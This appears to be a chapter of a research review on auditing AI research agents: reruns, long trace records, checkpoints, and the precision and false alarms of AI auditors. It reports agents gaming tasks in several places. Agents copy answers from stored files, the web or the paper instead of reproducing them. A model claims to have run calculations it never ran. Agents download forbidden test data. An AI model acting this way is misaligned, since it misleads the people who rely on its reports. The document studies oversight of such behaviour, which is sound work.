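The cause of a failed rerun is not always obvious. One report gave an image quality of 32.24 on a standard scale, but ReAgent obtained 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment and reported the check as blocked. An auditor that compared only the two numbers would have accused the research agent of reporting a false result.

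Cost is another obstacle. If the original experiment took a week on many graphics cards, few people will pay to repeat it for an audit. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the research judgement of AI agents, avoids this problem by limiting each experiment to 45 minutes of machine time and each rerun to 35. The agents know these limits when they plan their experiments. The limits allow early tests of an idea but rule out research questions that need more computing.

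Repeating a large experiment on less data or with less training can mislead an auditor, as the reversals in ABE-Ralph's runs show. A method designed for large data sets can lose on a small one even though the original claim is correct. Shen and colleagues saw a related mistake when Codex simplified an experiment to save computing time and concluded that it could not verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and obtained exactly the reported 99.42.

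Small reruns can still expose faults that do not depend on scale. In a few minutes, an auditor can show that a script prints the same score whatever data it receives, or that test recordings appear in the training set. But if a smaller rerun only gives a weaker result, the auditor should report the claim as unresolved.

### Keeping the old answers out of reach

A rerun is independent evidence only if the auditor cannot copy the result it is checking. In 20 of the original CORE-Bench tasks, an agent could take a shortcut such as reading the answer from a stored output file. In one run on the corrected tasks, an agent could not find the data because of a broken link, so it searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

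Even an auditor that is meant to run the code can be influenced by seeing the expected answer. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Given only the available code and data, Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten as impossible in every run. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it, although ten tasks is a small sample. A simple precaution is to have one agent run the code without seeing the reported results, and a separate program compare the numbers afterwards.

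The auditor should also rerun the code on a separate machine or in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. This protects the original files and keeps faulty code from damaging anything else. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents likewise cannot change the original files. *rTaste* reruns code on a new machine and deletes the earlier results first, so the rerun fails if the code depends on a file left over from an earlier run.

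Finally, someone has to verify that the auditor ran the code. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents ten answers in which a model stated that it had run a calculation when it had not. Two experts confirmed every case. The search looked only for certain phrases, so it does not show how often this happens. *ReproBridge* guards against it with a second auditor, which traces each new number to the script and run that produced it and uses timestamps to check the order of events. The computing system should write the log of the auditor's runs, as it should for the research agent's.

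## What happens when the record is too long to read reliably?

Even an auditor that reruns the code needs the record of the original run, because only the record can show which script produced a number, what the agent tried first and what it left out of the report. This record may be too long for the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Even if it fits, it may be long enough that the model overlooks or distorts parts of it.

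### Records that do not fit

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose M3 model accepts inputs of that length, calls very long inputs "table stakes" for the leading proprietary models and charges a higher rate above 512,000 tokens. *CTXAgent* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, runs Claude Opus 5.5 with context settings of 200,000 and 1 million tokens.

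A million tokens is enough for the code of most projects. At ten tokens a line, the 42,000 lines of code in an average Kosmos run come to 420,000 tokens. Logs can be much longer. Suppose the training program in the bird project writes a line of 40 tokens after each of 20,000 training steps. Its three runs then produce 2.4 million tokens of logs, not counting the trace or the scripts.

Keeping only the most recent part of the record is the simplest response but a poor one for an audit, because errors tend to enter early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the typical error occurred 18% of the way through. In the bird project, the agent makes its plan and divides the data near the start, so an auditor that received only the last part of the trace would see three normal training runs and a well-written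 report.

### Records that fit but get misread

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested how agents perform as the amount of material grows. In one of its 15 tasks, the agent has to find a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then list them in a spreadsheet. The benchmark kept the instructions the same but added courses, messages and distractions, until the material an agent needed to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each length had 75 test cases, and a program checked the final result.

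| Model | Context window | Solved at 8,000 tokens | At 64,000 | At 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 17.3% |

When the material came to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 21.3% of the cases, although its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of what it accepts. The size of the context window was therefore not the main problem. Part of the decline may come from added work rather than length, because the agent has more to do when a student has more courses.

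Several of the failures would be serious in an audit. One agent had to search a shop's catalogue of more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and concluded that there was none. An auditor that did this with log files would report no errors after reading only some of them. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. An auditor that made this mistake could accuse a research agent of misreporting a correct number.

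Newer models do much better. On the 256,000-token cases, MiniMax M3 scores 49.3%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max reaches 86.7% with Scroll, a system from *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026). The same model scores only 65.3% when it relies on summaries of its earlier work instead, so how an agent handles a long record now matters a great deal.

### Many errors, one of them decisive

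A long trace also contains many mistakes that don't matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381, an average of 7.62 per run. In each run, one error was decisive, meaning it was the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 205 (61.9%), and 104 persisted to the end. The remaining 22 were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later step depended on the count.

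If an auditor listed every error it found, the decisive one would be hard to pick out among those that were repaired. Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, therefore follows each error through the rest of the run.

1. It looks for steps that contradict the task, an earlier observation or the agent's own reasoning. For each one, it must quote both the mistaken statement and the text that the statement contradicts.
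2. It groups steps that repeat the same mistake.
3. It checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake, and whether the mistake left a lasting effect. A correction that used up more than half of the run counts as a lasting effect.
4. A language model chooses the decisive error from the candidates that remain.

Qi and colleagues compared TrajDebug with seven models that received the whole run and a single instruction to name the decisive step. The table gives the results for four of the seven groups of runs.

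| Failed runs | Average steps | Best of seven models, single instruction | TrajDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for automatically assembled teams of agents | 8.7 | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Customer service | 29.3 | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Questions for a hand-built team of agents | 51.6 | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| Software repair | 119.7 | 17.4% | 24.4% |

On the longest runs, TrajDebug named the right step about one time in four. These groups differ in more than length, since a mistake is harder to find in a large program than in a conversation about an order. The human annotators also had more trouble with software repair, where their agreement was 0.67, than with customer service, where it was 0.91 (1 is perfect).

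An auditor can often get close to an error without finding the exact step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, tested their own system on 184 failed runs, the two groups of question-answering runs in the table above. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of the runs. The same model reading each run in one go identified it in only 17.9%, but came within three steps in 68.5%, almost as often as DeFA (71.7%). However, 126 of these runs average fewer than nine steps, so "within three steps" can cover most of a run. The result may therefore be less useful than it seems, even for a person who will check the surrounding steps anyway.

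The figure for a single reading also depends heavily on the set-up. When Qi and colleagues gave the previous version of GLM the same 184 runs, it named the right step in about 34% of them. DeFA did much better on a second collection, where experimenters had planted the errors. It found the exact step in 80.3% of those runs, compared with 69.7% for a single reading. This fits the suspicion that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones, although the two collections differ in other ways.

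### Evidence that nobody used

The trace often already contains evidence against an error. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response removed the error.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different person, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, although its screen had twice shown evidence of the mix-up.

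These findings are encouraging for auditors, because a second reader could use the evidence that the agents ignored. They are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Claude, not a person, annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high in only 38 cases. A reader who knows that a run failed can also recognise a warning more easily. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". But 200,000 characters is perhaps 50,000 tokens, a small fraction of a large context window.

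Most of the agents in these runs answered questions from the web, served customers or repaired software, and none carried out a research project. The experimenters also knew that every run had failed. A research run usually ends with a plausible report, so its auditor must first decide whether anything went wrong.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also includes successful runs. People labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong, and 20 models then did the same task. The models tended to call steps correct and often confused harmless exploration with error. Average run length ranged from 3 to 16 steps across the groups, so the models were lenient even when length was hardly an issue, and shortening the record will not fix this.

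### Splitting the record

An auditor can divide a long record into chunks and read each one separately, which solves the problem of length and gives the model less to keep track of in each reading. But it can then miss errors that are visible only when two chunks are read together. In the bird project, the trace starts with a plan for five training runs, but only three were done, the last of them near the end of the trace. A reader of either part alone would see nothing wrong. Comparing every chunk with every other one would help, but 20 chunks make 190 pairs, and comparing pairs can still miss errors that involve three places.

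DeFA reduces this loss by adjusting chunk boundaries to keep a command and its output together where possible. It also gives the model one chunk in full with summaries of all the others, so that the model can trace where information came from and whether a later step used it. Accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed the splitting. With splitting, however, the model can find a connection between two chunks only if a summary mentions it.

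### Summaries, and summaries of summaries

Summaries often leave out details an auditor needs, such as the exact number of files or a warning about the data, because they seemed unimportant at the time. If the first summaries are still too long, the auditor has to summarise them again, and each round loses more. If each round preserved 90% of the details that matter, three rounds would preserve 73%.

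Lin and colleagues measured how much is lost when summaries replace the original record, using conversation histories of 10 million tokens. Scroll, which keeps the originals, scored 73.1 out of 100 on questions about the histories. A version that replaced the originals with summaries scored 19.9 overall and close to zero on questions that needed exact values. Scroll's developers ran this comparison themselves, and a better summariser might have lost less. Still, number tracing would be impossible if the record no longer contained exact values.

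Summaries do much less harm to agents that write code. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested agents that compressed their history whenever it approached a limit. On a standard set of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol did at least as well with compression as without it at every setting, and up to 4.4 percentage points better. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse only at the tightest setting, by 1.2 points. This is probably because the current state of the program remains on disk, where the agent can read it again, but an auditor is more interested in how the program reached that state.

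Who writes the summary also matters, because a research agent will carry its own misunderstandings into any summary it writes. To avoid relying on a single version, TrajDebug keeps three for each step: the original text, a medium summary and a brief one. It uses the original for the step being examined and the shorter versions for distant parts of the run.

### Searching with tools

An auditor can search the record instead of reading it from start to finish. Lin and colleagues compared searching with using summaries by giving Qwen3.8-Max the LOCA-bench tasks with four ways of handling older material.

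| What happened to older material | Solved at 128,000 tokens | Solved at 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries replaced it | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| The agent could recall it with a search tool | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| The agent wrote programs to process it | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Search alone was hardly better than summaries. Letting the agent write programs produced the large gain. Scroll's further advantage at 256,000 tokens was one test case out of 75.

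Scroll stores every message, command and output unchanged in a numbered log. The model writes short programs that search the log and run calculations on the results, and it reads only what those programs print. When old material leaves the context, Scroll keeps a short headline and the material's location in the log. On the 10-million-token histories, the model read 105,000 tokens for a typical question, about 1% of the history.

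For the bird project, a few lines of code could open every log, print the last accuracy in each and count the files. The auditor would then read three numbers instead of 2.4 million tokens. Looping through all the files also avoids the mistake made by the agent that looked at only the first 100 products.

This method requires the auditor to know what to look for. An auditor who doesn't suspect that the training and test sets contain near-identical recordings won't search for them. A search can also find only part of the evidence. When Lin and colleagues increased the history in another test from about 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens, Scroll still correctly answered every question about a single statement by the user, but its accuracy on questions that combined several conversations fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. The method also needs a model that programs well. With a small open model in place of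 Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll solved only 22.7% of the longest LOCA-bench cases.

### A cheap filter before the model

A fixed program or a small model can scan the whole record and pass only the suspicious parts to a more expensive auditor. This can work very well for faults that leave a recognisable trace. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 184 failed runs for signs that the model provider had cut a run short. In 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system, the provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple text search found all of these cases, which the existing labels had no category for.

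The auditor never reads what the filter rejects, so it can't catch flaws the filter misses. If the filter forwards 80% of the flaws and the auditor catches 90% of those, the combined recall is only 72%. Filters are especially likely to miss silent bugs. A filter that looks for error messages would find nothing in the bird project, where all three runs finished normally and the accuracy was excellent.

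A safer use of a filter is to decide what the auditor reads first. The auditor can then use the rest of its budget to read a random sample of the parts the filter rejected. If the sample contains flaws, the filter is missing too much.

### Structured checkpoints

The research system can also organise its record while it works. DiscoveryAgent, by Queen and colleagues, divides a project into rounds that each test one hypothesis, and each round into queries. The checkpoint for each query holds the agents' conversations, the results so far, the current report and the settings, along with a readable version of the query and its result. Each code change carries the number of the round and query that produced it, so an auditor can go from a round's summary to a query and then to the matching code.

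The checkpoints keep the original material, unlike summaries. But someone has to build the structure before the run begins, and it cannot recover output that an agent never saved. The auditor may also trust the agent's own summaries too much, because they are the easiest part to find.

Queen and colleagues tested whether this structure helps. They took three systems that had worked on the same problem, classifying stars whose brightness varies, and extracted 50 claims from each system's final report. In each of five trials per system, they falsified a different selection of 25 claims. They changed numbers and sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed caveats and invented validation steps. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol then had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The auditor and its instructions stayed the same, but the records differed:

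- DiscoveryAgent left its structured checkpoints.
- Kosmos left 50 packages of notebooks (files that combine code with its output), memory transcripts and other results.
- A general coding agent left a working folder with logs in order of time, code, data and figures.

Queen and colleagues scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

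An auditor that finds 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flags one true claim has 96% precision and 96% recall, so its F1 is 0.96. An auditor that flags all 50 claims has 100% recall but 50% precision, so its F1 is 0.67.

With DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints, the auditor scored 0.965. It scored lower on the other two records, and the gap widened when lower tiers of GPT-5.6 did the auditing. Without a record, the score for DiscoveryAgent's claims fell to 0.268. If at least half of its flags were right, the auditor found only four or five of the 25 false claims. It could answer "uncertain", which did not count as a flag, so the low score is probably due more to caution than to bad guesses.

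Auditors can miss errors even when the record contains the evidence needed to catch them. In the Kosmos report, Queen and colleagues changed the reported share of stars with measurements in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught the change. The data summary did not give the true value but pointed to another file that did. In the coding agent's report, they deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion. The evidence was spread over separate experiments, and no single record connected them.

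Queen and colleagues also built the winning format. Each system's claims came from its own report, so some sets may have been easier to check. Language models rated the difficulty of the false claims afterwards, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty. That makes an unfair selection less likely, but a test by another group would be more convincing.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of length. DiscoveryAgent's run consisted of only four rounds and 38 queries, and nobody repeated the test with longer versions of the same records. The false claims were changes to the report, not errors in the research, so an auditor could score perfectly by comparing the report with the records and still approve a project that had trained on its test data.

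### A download traced to one round

One DiscoveryAgent project ran into that problem. The agent was instructed to predict how changes to a protein affect its function without obtaining the test data. An auditor noticed that the agent was using stored predictions, traced them back through the record to a download that contained the test data, and identified the round in which the download took place.

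Queen and colleagues restored the project to its state at the end of Round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files more strictly, and resumed from Round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data. The blocked addresses are a stronger safeguard than the audit results, because the auditor may have missed something.

Without the checkpoints, Queen and colleagues would probably have had to discard the whole run, because they could not have known which results the download had affected. They did exclude a Kosmos run on the same task after discovering that it had retrieved the correct answers from the internet. Kosmos ran on its developer's website, where they had no comparable way to return to an earlier state.

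An audit of another DiscoveryAgent project found a naturally occurring flaw. The agent had to identify families of related genes, and in Round 3 it grouped them by the first letters of their names. Every gene whose name began with "CD" ended up in one family, whether or not the genes were related. The code ran normally, so a search for error messages would not have revealed the flaw, but the round's conclusion was unreliable. The auditor found the mistake only after the project had finished all 13 rounds.

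## How many false alarms do auditors raise, and what do they cost?

The share of an auditor's flags that are wrong depends partly on how much of the work is sound. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78.3% of flawed projects and flagged 30.0% of sound ones. If a laboratory used it on 1,000 projects, 100 of them flawed, it would flag about 78 of the flawed projects and 270 of the 900 sound ones. So 78 of its 348 flags would be right, a precision of about 22%.

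The general formula is

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The table applies it to four base rates and adds the time a person needs to check every flag. It assumes 30 minutes per flag, which is only a guess. Confirming that a log is missing takes a minute, while a suspected leak may call for a new training run.

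| Flawed projects per 1,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Precision | Hours of checking | Hours per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 297 | 3% | 152 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% | 174 | 2.2 |
| 280 | 219 | 216 | 50% | 218 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 392 | 150 | 72% | 271 | 0.7 |

The third row is close to the share of FARS papers in which volunteers recorded an integrity violation. The last row matches Luo and colleagues' test, in which half the projects were flawed.

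When most projects are sound, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. With 100 flawed projects, perfect recall would increase precision only from 22% to 27%, while halving the false-positive rate would increase it to 37%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 8.7%.

### Buying recall with false alarms

An auditor can catch more flaws by reading the work repeatedly or by objecting more readily, but it then flags more sound work too. Dong measured this trade-off in the study of short, general-purpose programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 small Python problems, for which the typical reference solution is six lines long. Dong kept the solutions that passed the tests the model could see. Of these, 910 also passed a set of hidden tests, and the 110 that failed counted as defective.

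CrossAudit's usual auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the 110 defective programs and 150 of the correct ones eight times each. A program counted as flagged if any reading produced a blocker. The table also shows the results when Dong changed the instructions, the model or the rule for counting flags. The last column applies each pair of rates to all 1,020 programs.

| Auditor and rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
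|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 18% |
| The same, counting advisory findings too | 34.5% | 19.3% | 18% |
| The same, with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 17% |
| Three groups of models, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12% |
| The same, counting advisory findings too | 59.1% | 34.0% | 17% |

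Recall ranges from 4% to 61%, but at every setting more than three quarters of the flags are on programs that pass all the tests. Flagging programs at random would give a precision of 11%, and the best setting only doubles that. Repeated reading has diminishing returns, though the eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points of recall.

Adding an instruction to find what the visible tests do not cover doubled the auditor's recall and more than doubled its false-positive rate. In a smaller experiment, Dong let the model that wrote the code revise it once after the audit. The instruction made the auditor flag many more defective programs, but the share of revised programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

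The rule for counting flags can change which auditor looks better. If only blockers count, GPT-5.6 Terra catches 33 defective programs and Claude Sonnet catches 4. If advisory findings count too, Sonnet catches 65 and Terra 38. Sonnet often raised objections but rarely marked them as blockers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CrossAudit ran Sonnet at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so repeated readings could add little.

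These rates should not be applied to research projects. The programs are tiny, and the visible tests had already removed the easier bugs, which lowers recall. Some hidden tests also require behaviour that the task description didn't specify. A research project gives an auditor more evidence, but also many more things to object to. The study is better evidence of how the two rates move together than of how high either would be in other settings.

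### Why auditors object to sound work

Some false alarms come from simple errors of fact or calculation. In Dong's test on tables of scientific data, Claude Haiku 4.5 served as a second auditor and flagged 67 of the 140 clean samples. For at least 48 of them, it made a claim that the file contradicted, such as giving the wrong number of rows or saying a column was missing when it was there. A short program could have counted the rows correctly. In *RTLReviewBench*, the test on code for computer chips, models rejected correct designs after misapplying a rule about how many digits a number may have.

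Auditors also invent requirements. The chip reviewers demanded a particular delay or reset method that the specification didn't mention. Some rejected a legal feature of the programming language because an older version lacks it. An auditor of a research project could similarly insist on ten training runs when the plan promised three. Ten might be better, but a report based on three would still be accurate.

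In other cases, the auditor judges the wrong thing. In Dong's SciCode study, naming the single step under audit instead of the whole research problem nearly halved the flags on correct code.

The remaining false alarms are about minor issues. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged only four clean samples in the data test, each time for insufficiently detailed column descriptions. More detail would have been reasonable, but nothing was wrong with the data. How to prevent a false alarm depends on its cause. A program can check a row count, and clearer instructions can prevent a mistake about scope, but deciding whether a missing description matters requires judgement about the project's purpose.

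### False alarms that prove right

A flag on supposedly clean work may reveal a mistake by the person who built the test. In Dong's study of reported results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean projects, a false-positive rate of 16% at face value. Eight of those flags were correct, and removing those eight projects leaves 4 false alarms among 66, or 6%. In an earlier trial run, the auditor had objected that no file performed the run described in the report. Dong agreed and added such a file to every project.

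The result for the short programs was less clear. Dong had GPT-5.6 Terra read the 150 correct programs afresh, and it flagged 20. Another model extracted the inputs that the flags mentioned, and Dong ran each program and its reference solution on them. The outputs differed for two flags and matched for nine. The other nine flags named no usable input, so Dong could not check them this way.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed 424 correct and 612 buggy programs, all short functions in Python or Java. Farrag had first checked the labels against the strongest public tests. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix.

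Farrag then looked for inputs on which the supposedly correct programs failed, and found that 79 of the 424 were defective. One was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which 7 does not divide. With corrected labels, the false-positive rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag concentrated on programs that a model had rejected and may have missed defects in programs that every model accepted. The rates also depend on what counts as a defect. Of the 79 programs, 29 fail only at a numeric limit, for example when a number grows too large for its storage. If those 29 count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

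Farrag repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen, whose models rejected 60.7% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix. Farrag's models rejected 20.3% when scored in the same way on the same programs. Newer models and a different set-up therefore account for most of the drop from 60.7% to 5.9%, and better labels account for much of the rest. A published false-positive rate can mislead if it comes from older models or unchecked labels.

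### How widely auditors differ

*RTLReviewBench* gives the clearest comparison between models, because it pairs each of 114 correct designs with a faulty one that has the same specification. Each of the 12 models judged one design at a time without running it. The table shows five of the models, with the precision each would have if one design in ten were faulty.

| Model | Faulty designs caught | Correct designs rejected | Precision at a 10% base rate |
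|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% | 16% |

GPT-4.1 catches a slightly larger share of faulty designs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but most of its flags would be wrong, while most of Haiku's would be right. Larger models do not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of the correct designs, six times as many as Haiku.

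The designs are single modules of at most 134 lines, each with a complete specification. A study of statistical workflows by Chelate and Heuer (2026), which Dong cites, is closer to research. In that study, models detected almost all the planted flaws but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

### Real bugs that nobody fixes

Even a correct finding can waste time if the fault does not matter. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied this in 20 open-source projects. They took the code as it stood at the start of 2025, collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and then had ten models search the old code for bugs.

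The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of the bugs the maintainers had fixed. No more than 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs, so by that standard more than nine in ten findings were false alarms.

However, most of the findings that matched no fix were real. In a sample, a panel of models tried to trigger each reported bug with realistic input and confirmed 84% of these unmatched findings. Paina and colleagues graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. The panel confirmed 64–73% of findings from three of the auditing models and 89–95% from the others.

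Maintainers had not yet got to some of these bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that a perfect tool, one that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have scored only 26–47% precision in this test. But at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the models' valid findings would remain unfixed for at least a decade.

The models also report different kinds of problems from those the maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings but only 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often added support for input the program was supposed to accept but did not handle. People notice such gaps when they use the program, whereas the models mostly read the code.

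GPT-5.6 Sol's best run produced 8,285 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. An auditor of research can apply a stricter test of relevance than a general bug finder, by checking whether a fault would change a number or a conclusion in the report. A script that crashes on an empty folder has a real bug, but the bug doesn't affect a study that had no empty folders.

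### What a flag has to be worth

OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agent Codex rests on an explicit comparison of costs and benefits. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in 2024, but for simpler tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, consider a finding worth showing only if its expected value is positive:

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0

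Here *P* is the probability that the finding is correct, *S* the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth showing:

*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a finding takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour, for example by interrupting other work. If a correct finding saves five hours, a finding is worth showing when it has at least an 18% chance of being correct. The threshold rises to 50% if a correct finding saves only an hour and a half, and drops to 1% if it saves a group 100 hours. The auditor with 22% precision in the opening example would break even if each flaw it found saved about four hours.

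Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall to raise precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

During training, OpenAI accepts more false alarms because automated checks grade the model's code and no person has to read every objection. But false alarms can do harm even when no one reads them. Farrag ran the fixes that models had proposed for programs they wrongly rejected. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the labels were corrected, 35 failed the tests or did not run. A research agent that accepted one of these 35 fixes without testing it would have broken correct code.

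### Evidence for every flag

Flags are quicker to check when the auditor has to give evidence. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor. It traced the function from 35 and 21 to 14 and 21, and showed that the next step would use 14 and 21 again, so the function would never finish. A reader can confirm this in a minute without studying the rest of the code.

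In Farrag's study, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false-positive rate but had almost no effect on recall, which was about 99% either way. If 10 of every 100 programs were buggy, this request would cause two additional false alarms and produce nine fixes that pass the tests. That is probably worthwhile for a person who has to repair the code, but software that uses only the verdict would get more false alarms and no benefit.

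A model's written reason for a flag is weak evidence if nobody checks it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of all the faulty designs. Requiring each flag to identify a real error would cut its recall almost in half. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall would not change, because it identified the real fault in all 113 faulty designs it flagged.

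Requiring a demonstration of each fault is stricter and can reduce recall much more. Paina and colleagues tested a tool that writes a rule the program should always obey and searches for an input that breaks it. On the Python projects, 15.5% of its findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, compared with 6.7% for the same model reading the code in small portions. But the tool found only 0.9% of those bugs, while the model reading the code found 6.1%. In research, this requirement would exclude faults that no single input can reveal, such as a conclusion that goes beyond the results.

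Auditors can also receive evidence before they decide. Farrag showed the models what each program returned for the examples in its task description. This lowered the false-positive rate by 1.5 points under the original labels, and the models caught slightly more bugs. Under the corrected labels, the reduction was only 0.4 points and could be due to chance.

### A second look

Rerunning the same model on the same work removes few false alarms. In *RTLReviewBench*, three models each judged every design five times, and the majority verdict was no more accurate than a single one. At least 93% of the designs received the same verdict all five times, so the models were repeating their mistakes. Paina and colleagues had more success by keeping only the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna reported in all ten of its runs. This raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5% but discarded many real findings, since on average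 only 57% of one run's findings appeared in another.

Three other methods helped more. The first has the model reason before it gives its verdict. The second flags a design only if two different models reject it. In the third, a program runs the model's proposed fix beside the original code and withdraws the flag if both behave the same or if the fix fails where the original works.

| Method | Material | Correct items flagged | Flaws caught |
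|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 reasons first | Chip designs | 58.8% → 19.3% | 98.2% → 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B reasons first | Chip designs | 38.6% → 15.8% | 96.5% → 96.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 must agree with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chip designs | 5.3% → 0.9% | 99.1% → 96.5% |
| A program tests the proposed fix | Python functions | 12.5% → 8.6% | 99.2% → 98.8% |

Whether the verdict or the explanation comes first makes a large difference for models that do not reason at length by default. If they state the verdict first, they rarely change it, even when their explanation contradicts it. Telling them to trace the design step by step had little effect if the verdict still came first. Stronger models gained little from putting the explanation first because they already reason before answering.

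In Farrag's study, testing the proposed fix removed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct programs. It also removed 11 correct rejections of buggy ones, which lowered recall very little. The test takes little compute, but it needs code that runs in seconds and inputs to run it on. In a research project, each test might require training two models.

Requiring two models to agree can also discard real discoveries that only one of them makes. A second model is more useful for deciding what to run. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 chip designs, and 217 of those joint verdicts were right. Simulating only the nine disputed designs would settle most of the remaining errors. A research group could likewise rerun code only for the findings on which two auditors disagree.

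### Thresholds and rankings

A severity threshold is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect is the hardest to predict. In Dong's study, counting only blockers lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's false-positive rate from 19.3% to 16.0% and its recall by 4.5 points. The same threshold lowered Claude Sonnet's false-positive rate from 34.0% to 3.3%, but kept only 4 of the 65 defective programs it had flagged. The models evidently apply the label "blocker" differently, so a group that changes its auditor has to measure the false-positive rate and recall again.

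Instructions can also move the threshold. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer guidelines ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. With more permissive guidelines, recall rose and precision fell. Giving the reviewer access to the whole project and letting it run code improved both, so it makes sense to do that before adjusting the threshold.

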